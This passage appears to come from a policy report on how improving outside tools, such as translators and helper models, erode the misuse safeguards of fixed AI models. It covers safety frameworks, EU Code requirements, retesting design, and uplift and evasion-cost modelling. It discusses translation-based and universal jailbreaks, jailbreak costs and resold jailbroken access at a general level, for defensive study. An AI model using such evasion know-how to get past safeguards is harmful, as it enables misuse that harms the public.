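Evidence about the other two leading American developers is thinner. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, after which Google tested more often and sped up work on its safeguards. A threshold can therefore change a company's behaviour, but the trigger here was the model's own ability, not an outside tool. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's misuse safeguards. If so, outsiders can't tell when a better tool has pushed a model below the required level.

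### How long the promises last

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic had released four more versions by July.

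*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how openly companies make such changes. The study traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Under a strict standard, a change counted as silent unless the account showed what changed and in which direction, and 64% of the changes were silent. The figure fell to 30% under a lenient standard, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment.

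Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Language models did most of the coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, anyone relying on a promise to retest old models should save a dated copy and compare it with the next version. Anthropic makes the comparison easier by publishing a marked-up text with nearly every recent revision.

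California's law on frontier AI gives the frameworks some legal force. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Breaking its own framework can cost it up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what counts as a violation.

### When the EU code requires a new assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. The drafters wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

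A company must redo its full risk assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. This applies even if the model itself hasn't changed. The Code's examples include serious incidents involving a similar model and developments suggesting that the original assessment is materially inaccurate. If a new translator made a model's safeguards fail much more often than the report assumed, the company would have to reassess the model.

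The Code also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, but it exempts a model whose capabilities, propensities and "affordances" have not changed. Affordances are roughly what a model's surroundings allow it to do. The Code lists them together with other sources of risk, and the list includes access to tools and interactions with other AI models. A translator that an attacker runs on a private computer probably isn't an affordance of the model, though the wording is ambiguous. If it isn't, a fixed model is exempt from the six-month update even while outside tools improve.

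| What happens | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| A better tool materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | Full reassessment and an updated report within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months pass and one of the company's most capable models has changed | Full reassessment and an updated report, with some exceptions |
| Six months pass and the model, including its affordances, is unchanged | No routine update |
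| Safeguards become, or are likely to become, materially less effective | A review of the company's framework |
| Twelve months pass without such a review | A review of the company's framework |

A company's duty to reassess depends on what it has reason to believe, so it might avoid a reassessment by not looking for problems. The Code partly addresses this by requiring "appropriate" monitoring for as long as a model is on the market. It suggests methods such as bounties and watching public forums, and it requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must also schedule lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. The Code suggests the passage of time as one trigger.

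The report must list foreseeable conditions under which the argument for the model's safety would fail. A company could make the duty to update much more concrete by stating in that list that the argument no longer holds if any public translator raises the attack success rate above 10%. If a translator did so, the company could hardly dispute that an update was needed.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with the underlying law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, with an extra year for models released before August 2025. So older models get the later deadline, even though they have had more time to fall behind outside tools.

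The AI Security Institute, Britain's government body for testing advanced AI, recommends regular reassessment more directly. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. It recommends retests because safeguards that were strong enough at launch may not stay so, for example as people develop new jailbreaks. It also recommends "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time. These recommendations are not binding, but they apply to a fixed model as much as to a changing one.

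### A test that isolates the tool

A fairly simple test would give developers the evidence they need. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model, with the exact weights, classifiers, instructions and settings from launch, and sends it the same requests through older and newer tools, with the same number of attempts each time.

Testing the live service and a copy without safeguards alongside the pinned copy would help to explain the results. The live service's classifiers may have improved since launch. If a new translator makes attacks more successful against the pinned copy but not against the live service, the updates have kept up with the translator. If the translator also gets more useful answers from the copy without safeguards, it is preserving meaning better, and the gain against the pinned copy doesn't come only from evading safeguards.

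*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) finds that companies rarely test models both with and without safeguards. Recording which safeguard stopped each request is useful too. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that testing safeguards one at a time helps locate a weakness, while testing them together shows how the whole system behaves.

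The test should include several hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones on similar subjects, which measure the benign refusal rate. The developer should keep the requests private. A pinned model can't learn the test because its weights don't change, but a later model can if the requests end up in its training data, and it would then look safer than it is.

The developer should also record the date each tool was used, because hosted translators change. It should save every translated request, recording and image the tools produce. Those files preserve an old tool's work on the requests, but a translator that has been withdrawn can't translate the model's new replies. The panel of tools should therefore include some that anyone can download and rerun years later, such as Meta's NLLB-200.

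Base64 would make a useful control because it can't improve. Its results against a pinned model should hardly change from one run to the next. If they change noticeably, the judge or the supposedly pinned model has probably changed.

The developer could run the whole test every three months, and rerun part of it after a major release, such as a translator that adds many languages. For helper models, the capability-gap curve can show early which releases are worth testing. The developer should decide in advance what result would require action and how quickly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a month for the response. For an open-weight model, the results would mainly inform the developer's next release.

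### Separating the tool from the model

Companies usually improve their models while other companies improve the tools. To separate the two effects, a developer can test an old and a new tool on both the pinned model and its successor. The attack success rates in this example are invented.

| | Old translator | New translator |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned model | 10% | 15% |
| New model | 4% | 5% |

A company that tested only its latest model with the latest translator would report that the rate fell from 10% to 5%. That is true for customers who upgraded, but the rate rose to 15% for anyone still using the old model.

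The new translator adds 5 points against the pinned model but only 1 point against the new one, so how the overall fall of 5 points divides between translator and model depends on which changes first. If the translator changes first, it adds 5 points and the new model then removes 10. If the model changes first, it removes 6 points and the translator then adds 1. Averaging the two orders gives 3 points added by the translator and 8 removed by the new model, but these averages don't describe users of either model. The top row matters for the safety of a fixed model. The bottom row helps a company decide whether moving customers to the new model would solve the problem.

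Earlier experiments filled in only part of such a table. Lee and colleagues varied the model in their tests with MultiJail, and Deng and colleagues varied the translation in theirs.

### How many requests it takes

A small test would miss most changes of this size. Suppose the true success rate is *p*₁ with the old tool and *p*₂ with the new one, and each tool gets its own random set of requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of requests needed per tool is about

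*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 10% to 15%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680.

| Old tool | New tool | Requests per tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

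Many public test sets are too small for this. JailbreakBench, for example, has 100 harmful requests. With that many requests per tool, a developer would detect a rise from 10% to 15% only about 19% of the time. The last row matters for the best-defended models, because even a moderately large test can miss a doubling of their rate.

Sending the same requests through both tools reduces the number needed, because some requests fail or succeed with either tool. Suppose 8% of requests succeed only with the new tool and 3% succeed only with the old one. The rise is still 5 points, but detecting it would take only about 340 requests, each sent through both tools. Comparing the translator's effect on two models takes more requests. In the example above, showing that 5 points really differs from 1 point would take about 1,500 separate requests in each of the four cells.

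Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A developer that compares the old and new versions of five tools every three months makes 20 comparisons a year, and even if no new version has any effect, about one comparison will look significant by chance. To check alarms, the developer needs a reserve of fresh requests, because a pinned model with fixed settings gives nearly the same answers when the same requests are repeated.

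### What the test costs

Running the test is cheap. With 680 harmful and 680 harmless requests and ten tool versions, one run takes 13,600 exchanges. At an assumed two cents per exchange, including automated grading, the total is about $270. Giving every harmful request 25 attempts, as Panfilov and colleagues did, would raise it to about $3,500. Measuring each of 20 languages separately, with one attempt per request, would cost about $5,400. Even at ten times the assumed price, the test would be affordable for a company that trains frontier models.

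People's time costs more. If native speakers spent three minutes on each answer and checked 5% of the answers in the basic version, they would need 34 hours per run. A full reassessment under the EU Code is a much larger job. The European Commission considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests. The routine runs could count as the Code's lighter tests, which don't have to meet its full standards, and developers could do a full reassessment only when those runs find something serious.

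### Judges that miss harmful answers

Automated judges are a more serious weakness, because they may work less well in some languages than in others. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in both English and isiXhosa, but correctly flags 90% of harmful answers in English and only 60% in isiXhosa. If 10% of attacks succeed in English, the measured success rate is 10.8%. If a new translator then lets attackers succeed 15% of the time in isiXhosa, the measured rate is 10.7%, slightly lower than before even though attacks succeed 50% more often.

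Translating all answers into English before grading would help, but only if the developer uses the same translator every time. Otherwise a better translator could raise the measured rate by making harmful answers easier for the judge to recognise. The developer should separately test whether a new translator gives the attacker a more usable answer. Native speakers should also grade a sample in every language, including some answers the judge marked as safe. If the developer replaces the judge, the new one can regrade the stored answers from earlier runs to keep results comparable across runs.

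### Tools that nobody has thought to include

A fixed panel can't detect a kind of tool that isn't in it. It can also miss a clever new use of familiar tools, as the participants who beat Anthropic's unchanged classifiers in 2025 showed. The measured rate is therefore closer to a lower limit on what attackers can do than to an estimate of it. The frameworks have the same gap, since Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

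Bounties, incident reports and outside researchers can fill part of this gap. When one of them turns up a new kind of tool, the developer can add it to the panel and run it against the pinned model straight away. This gives a baseline for later versions, which is much harder to reconstruct if the old model is gone. The AI Security Institute calls repeat evaluations "essential for tracking capabilities and safeguards over time".

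### How much to publish

Attackers could use a table of success rates by language and tool to decide where to start. The EU code lets companies remove such details from published summaries if they would undermine the companies' safeguards, though the AI Office normally receives the full report. Anthropic's policy permits similar cuts for public safety, but the company must disclose that each one exists. Outside evaluators have more freedom under the EU code, since a company normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 working days.

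Secrecy also has drawbacks, because a company could easily use security as an excuse to hide a bad trend. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that published results are often too vague to inform policy. As a reasonable compromise, developers could publish the overall rate for each kind of tool, along with the number of requests and attempts and the rate for harmless requests. They would give the results for individual languages and products only to regulators and outside evaluators. Readers could then see whether an old model was getting easier to misuse without learning which translator to try. If a model can't be patched, as with downloaded weights, even the rate for each kind of tool might be worth withholding.

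## Putting a price on the dependency: a safety case for misuse safeguards

A developer's tests might show that a new translator raises the attack success rate against an old model from 10% to 15%. To decide how much to spend on a fix, the developer also needs to know how much extra harm that rise could cause. Clymer and colleagues describe a way to estimate this. The developer measures how long testers need to get past the safeguards and uses the result to calculate expected harm per year.

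The estimate is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The developer must argue that it has found the main way people could misuse the model, that its tests don't overestimate the safeguards, and that it will react in time if the safeguards weaken. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. But the calculation shows where to include the effect of outside tools, which most safety frameworks don't.

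### From testers' hours to an evasion-cost curve

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that someone pursuing a particular kind of harm would need to make. Testers then try to get answers, and the developer records how long they take. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer). The result is an evasion-cost curve for each tester, which relates the time spent getting past safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

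The shape of the curve depends on how the tester succeeds. A tester who needs a new trick for each request fulfils requests at a steady pace, while one who finds a universal jailbreak may take days on the first request and almost no time on the rest.

Account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. Whenever it would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total time. Another group estimates that added time by trying to get around the developer's identity checks.

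Clymer and colleagues focus on "novices", people who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The testers should be more skilled than the average novice and have at least the same resources, including the internet, black markets and other AI models. If a new translator or helper model lets testers get answers sooner, the curve shows that evading the safeguards takes less effort.

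But a curve measured in January reflects only the tools available in January, so Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously while the model is deployed, perhaps through a permanent bounty.

### The uplift model

The next step converts evasion cost into uplift, which Clymer and colleagues write as

*U* = *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>,

where *R*<sub>post</sub> is the expected yearly harm with the guarded model available and *R*<sub>none</sub> is the expected yearly harm without it. The two are

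*R*<sub>none</sub> = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*<sub>post</sub> = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Each integral is an average. It takes the chance of success after *t* weeks and weights it by how many people put in that much time. A final equation links the guarded model to an unguarded one:

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

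| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Number of attempts per year to cause the harm | Experts |
| *D* | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
| *t* | Time a person puts into an attempt | – |
| *f*(*t*) | How attempts are distributed over different lengths of time | Experts |
| *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the model | Experts |
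| *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) | The same chance with an unguarded model | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) | The same chance with the guarded model | The final equation |
| *r* | Number of requests fulfilled so far | – |
| *Q* | Requests a person gets through per week with an unguarded model | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to get past safeguards for *r* requests | Evasion-cost curves |

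The published formula for *R*<sub>none</sub> has a misprint. It uses *p*<sub>pre</sub>, the unguarded curve, but under the definitions it should use *p*<sub>none</sub>. As printed, the baseline would be the harm from an unguarded model, so the uplift remaining with safeguards could never be above zero.

The final equation describes safeguards purely as a delay. Suppose a person makes 30 requests a week with an unguarded model, so 60 requests take two weeks. If getting past the safeguards for those 60 requests takes another four weeks, the person's chance of success after six weeks with the guarded model equals the chance after two weeks with the unguarded one. A better tool reduces *E*(*r*), so the person can complete more requests in the same six weeks.

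Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. For example, they assume that the model affects risk only by saving time, and that people send it the same requests in the same order whether or not it has safeguards.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. People make 10 attempts a year to cause a certain harm, and each success does $1 million of damage. Half the attempts last 4 weeks and half last 12. The chance of success grows by 1.25 percentage points per week of work with an unguarded model, and by 0.25 points per week without any model.

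The average attempt lasts 8 weeks. Without a model, its chance of success is 8 × 0.25%, or 2%, so expected harm is 10 × $1 million × 2%, or $200,000 a year. With an unguarded model, the chance is 10% and expected harm is $1 million a year.

Now suppose a person has to spend two hours evading the safeguards for every hour of useful work. That leaves a third of their time for work, so the average chance of success is 3.3%. Expected harm is $333,000, of which $133,000 is uplift. If better tools then cut evasion to half an hour per hour of work, people can work for two thirds of their time. Expected harm doubles to $667,000, and uplift rises 3.5 times to $467,000.

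| Evasion time per hour of work | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.0% | $200,000 | $0 |
| 2 hours | 3.3% | $333,000 | $133,000 |
| 1 hour | 5.0% | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Half an hour | 6.7% | $667,000 | $467,000 |
| None | 10.0% | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |

Uplift grows faster than total harm because $200,000 of the harm would happen without the model. When evasion takes four hours per hour of work, the model provides no uplift. Above four hours, the formula gives a negative uplift, but in practice people would stop using the model, so the true figure would stay near zero. A tool that cut evasion time from eight hours to four would therefore do no measurable damage.

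Testers also differ, so using only their average time would understate the danger. If half of them need half an hour per hour of work and the other half need three and a half, the average is still two hours, but expected harm rises from $333,000 to $444,000. This is because the faster half add more expected harm than the slower half remove. Clymer and colleagues handle this by treating *E*(*r*) as a range of possible times rather than a single number.

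Easier evasion might also attract more people, but Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed. If the better tools in the example also led five more people a year to try, expected harm would be $1 million and uplift would be $800,000. That is as bad as removing the safeguards entirely with only the original ten people trying.

### When one jailbreak works for everything

Spending two hours on evasion for every hour of work slows an attacker throughout an attempt, whereas a universal jailbreak takes time mostly at the start. Suppose it takes two weeks to find and then works on every request. The average attempt has six weeks left for work, so expected harm is $750,000 and uplift is $550,000. If better tools cut the search by three quarters, to half a week, uplift rises to $738,000. The same proportional cut in evasion time multiplied uplift by 3.5 in the earlier example, but here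 it adds only about a third because a universal jailbreak that takes weeks rather than months to find already allows most of the harm.

Real search times appear to be much shorter than that. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in every system it tested. For some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, a large improvement in safeguards. But if a jailbreak that took 7 hours to find kept working for every later request, the search would take less than a fifth of one working week. In the example, that would reduce the uplift from an unguarded model by only about 3%.

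This probably makes things look worse than they are, because the institute's testers are experts and a novice would take longer. A developer can also use bans and patches to force people to repeat their search. Neither is possible with a downloaded model, and Davies also reports that models with open weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

A developer also can't use a model's general ability to estimate how hard its safeguards are to evade. According to Davies, capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, so the developer has to measure resistance directly.

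Some measurements are in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the tests by Timm and colleagues, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5's weakest field at $24. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, since nobody knows whether spending more would have worked, and it is less than half of what Clymer and colleagues' novice could spend. Their uplift model counts only time, so it would treat an expensive tool that saves time as free, which overstates the danger from a novice with little money.

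### When the alternative to the model improves

Better tools can also change the baseline. Clymer and colleagues compare the guarded model with no model, but someone who can't get past its safeguards may use a weaker open model instead. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore defines uplift as what the strong, guarded model adds to a weak one that answers harmful requests directly.

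Suppose the example also includes a new open model, which has no safeguards to evade and lets people gain 0.75 points per week of work. Expected harm without the guarded model is then $600,000 a year. If evading the guarded model's safeguards takes two hours per hour of work, that model adds no expected harm, because people gain points faster with the open one. If tools cut evasion to half an hour, the guarded model adds $67,000 a year, compared with $467,000 under the old baseline.

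Expected harm without the guarded model has tripled from $200,000 to $600,000, so the public is worse off even though the developer's estimated uplift has fallen. A low uplift figure can mean that the safeguards are strong, or only that other dangerous models are easy to get. A developer that reports uplift should also report the baseline, which is the expected harm without its model.

### The one-month rule

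In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer promises to act within a month if tests predict that risk will exceed the threshold. It can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say that the right period depends on how quickly someone could do serious harm with the model.

The safety case includes a simulation of a sudden failure of all safeguards, to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. Simulated novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the guarded model becomes as helpful as an unguarded one. With the chosen settings, yearly risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responded within one month would respond in time.

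The delay arises because attempts take weeks or months, so someone who finishes just after the jailbreak appears did nearly all the work with the safeguards in place. The same reasoning applies to the invented example, in which each hour of work at first requires two hours of evasion and the safeguards are then removed completely.

| Weeks since the safeguards failed | Expected harm, as a yearly rate |
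|---|---|
| 0 | $333,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 |
| 4 | $667,000 |
| 8 | $833,000 |
| 12 | $1,000,000 |

The one-month rule works with a threshold of $800,000, which gives the developer about seven weeks to act, but fails with a threshold of $500,000, which gives it two weeks. The three months in the simulation are therefore not a general safety margin. A developer has more time to act if it keeps its normal risk well below the threshold.

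Noticing the problem also takes time. If tests run every three months and responding takes another month, it can take four months to notice and fix a problem, which is longer than even the simulation allowed. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by having testers work continuously.

Outside researchers could help by reporting the jailbreaks they find. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers often lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

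A single deadline for every jailbreak is also crude. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The proposal resembles CVSS, which software companies use to score security flaws. A developer could set a deadline for each grade, such as two days for the worst and a month for the mildest.

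### Harms that need only a few requests

The argument assumes that causing harm takes a long time and many requests. If a person needs only three answers and can use them within days, a month is far too slow a response. The developer might not see any sign of misuse until the harm was done. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is difficult to make for such harms, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

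The evasion-cost curve is also less informative in these cases. A safeguard that adds an hour per request means weeks of extra work for a project with hundreds of requests, but only an afternoon for one with three, which few determined people would mind. Bans hardly matter to someone who never needs the account again, and patches come too late to stop them.

Another difficulty is that some kinds of misuse, such as computer crime, take too many forms for any set of test requests to cover. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get it with harder ones. This is a reasonable shortcut, but a new tool might help with some tasks much more than others, and the chosen tasks might not include the ones it helps with most.

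The one-month rule also fails for downloaded weights, which the developer can't withdraw.

### What jailbreak bounties reveal

Evasion cost would be easier to track if jailbreaks had a market price. The closest thing to a public price is the bounty some developers pay. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. For the programme that began in May 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports $25,000, while *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports $35,000. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000.

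Rising rewards could mean jailbreaks have become harder to find, since testers want more money for more work. They could equally mean companies now have more to lose from dangerous answers. OpenAI pays the same $50,000 for jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, so its rewards don't show which model is harder to break.

These rewards are also not true market prices. OpenAI chooses who may take part and requires participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's programme has similar rules. Unless many capable people have tried to claim a reward, the fact that it is unclaimed doesn't show that a jailbreak costs more than the reward. According to the Future of Life Institute, in mid-2025 DeepSeek had no bounty for universal jailbreaks and Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, so neither company offered a reward to compare.

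People don't work on jailbreaks only for the money. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts more than 300,000 chat interactions in the 2025 public challenge. Anthropic paid only about $15 per hour of participants' time, and most participants earned nothing. Contests offer larger sums, such as the $300,000 in prizes described in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), but they divide the money among many winners and many models.

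OpenAI pays far more for ordinary security flaws than for jailbreaks, up to $172,000 for exceptional flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A flaw in its own systems could expose customers' data, and the company would bear much of that cost itself, so the higher payout doesn't necessarily mean it considers jailbreaks less dangerous.

A bounty could measure tool progress much better if the developer kept the model and the reward unchanged. Suppose a company offered $50,000 every quarter for a new universal jailbreak of the same model version. If the first winner took ten weeks in the round that started in January and two weeks in the one that started in October, attacking that model would have become easier. Better tools might be the reason, though participants also learn from experience and from each other. No developer seems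 to run such a programme.

Clymer and colleagues use prices more directly, as a warning. The developer they describe buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay, then patches the weakness.

Criminals may be able to buy jailbroken access instead of finding a jailbreak themselves. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that in August 2026, a service reselling jailbroken access to mainstream models charged $12.99 to $99 a month, or five to seven cents a message at the advertised limits. A seller who spends $14,000 on finding a jailbreak and has 1,000 customers needs only $14 from each to recover the cost. A customer's evasion cost can therefore be a tiny fraction of what testers measure. But the subscription price doesn't show how good the answers are, and a service that can help with a scam may be no use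 for making a weapon.

### The price of solving CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are puzzles, such as distorted letters, that websites use to try to keep out automated programs. They offer a longer record of what happens when an obstacle becomes cheaper to overcome. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) studied businesses that solved them for spammers. In 2007, workers could earn as much as $10 per thousand solved. By 2010 the usual rate was 75 cents, and customers could buy a thousand solutions for as little as $1.

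Human workers did most of this solving. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than paying people to solve CAPTCHAs at 50 cents per thousand. Websites changed their puzzles long before a program could make that many attempts, so software remained worthwhile mainly against CAPTCHAs that rarely changed. A fixed AI model is like one of those CAPTCHAs, because anyone who invests in a tool for attacking it has plenty of time to recover the money.

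Outside software then improved. Bock, Patel and Hughey (2017), in *unCaptcha*, tested the spoken version of Google's CAPTCHA, which exists for people who can't see the pictures. Using free speech-recognition services from companies including Google and Microsoft, their system solved 85% of more than 450 challenges, in about five seconds each. Earlier speech services had not been accurate enough. In 2010, most paid services got 86–89% of picture puzzles right, with a median time of 14 seconds. Better speech recognition only partly explains the 2017 result, because Bock and colleagues also processed the recordings and the services' answers themselves. But general-purpose tools could now do most of the solving at almost no cost.

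Motoyama and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA remains useful even when people can pay to get past it, because it reduces the profit from abuse. They use an estimate that spammers earn about $0.00001 per message. At $1 per thousand solutions, a new email account has to send about 100 messages to recover the cost of its CAPTCHA, compared with 1,000 messages at $10 per thousand. A lower price therefore gives the website less time to detect and close the account before it becomes profitable. Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* likewise describes the CAPTCHA as a small fee and asks whether it deters enough abuse to be worthwhile.

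The comparison fits some kinds of AI misuse better than others. A person who sends a million fraudulent messages earns very little from each, so even a small extra cost per request could make the fraud unprofitable. Someone who wants to build a weapon isn't seeking a profit on each request and may need only a few hundred answers, so a dollar per answer would hardly matter, though a month of failed attempts might. Developers therefore need to watch the price per request for high-volume crimes, and the total time and skill required for rare, catastrophic ones.

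### Insuring a risk that changes during the policy

An insurer that covered misuse would face the same problem as the developer. If the developer in the invented example had to pay for all the uplift and bought a one-year policy on launch day, expected claims would be $133,000. If better tools arrived halfway through the year and took full effect at once, expected claims for the year would rise to $300,000, more than twice what the insurer had planned for, even though neither the model nor the developer's conduct had changed.

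The insurer could sell shorter-term policies, or base the price on repeated tests of the insured model with current tools. A developer would then pay more as its old model became easier to misuse, which would give it a reason to repair or retire the model. The insurer could also exclude losses from jailbreaks, but then the developer or the victims would bear that risk.

Insurance suits frequent, moderate losses better than rare disasters. An insurer can learn from many past cases of fraud, but it has no such record for AI-assisted attacks that kill thousands of people. The damage from such an attack could also exceed the policy's limit and the developer's ability to pay, in which case the premium would reflect only part of the expected harm.

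### Who pays if the developer does not

In the example, better tools add $333,000 a year to expected harm. If the developer neither pays for that harm nor spends money to prevent it, the victims bear the cost. They can't reduce it and probably don't know about it. The developer's income stays the same, so the change may not show up in its accounts.

This can lead a sensible company to a bad decision. Suppose that retraining a classifier for $100,000 a year would restore the original evasion cost and so prevent $333,000 of expected harm. The retraining is clearly worthwhile for society, but to a developer that pays none of the damages it is only a $100,000 expense. Sometimes the consequences reach the company, as they did with the export controls on Claude Fable 5, but a government is much less likely to notice a gradual fall in the evasion cost of an old model.

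Repairs can also burden legitimate users. Motoyama and colleagues found that as solving CAPTCHAs became cheaper, websites had to rely more on additional defences, such as checking new users' phone numbers, which cost more and annoyed legitimate visitors. Similarly, if better translators help criminals misuse an AI model, its developer may need stronger safeguards, which can raise computing costs and block harmless questions from users such as chemistry teachers. Motoyama and colleagues recommend using the expensive defences only once abuse becomes profitable. An AI developer could similarly ask for identification only after a user's requests begin to look suspicious. This works against a long project with many requests, but not against a harm that takes only three, which may be too few to raise suspicion in time.
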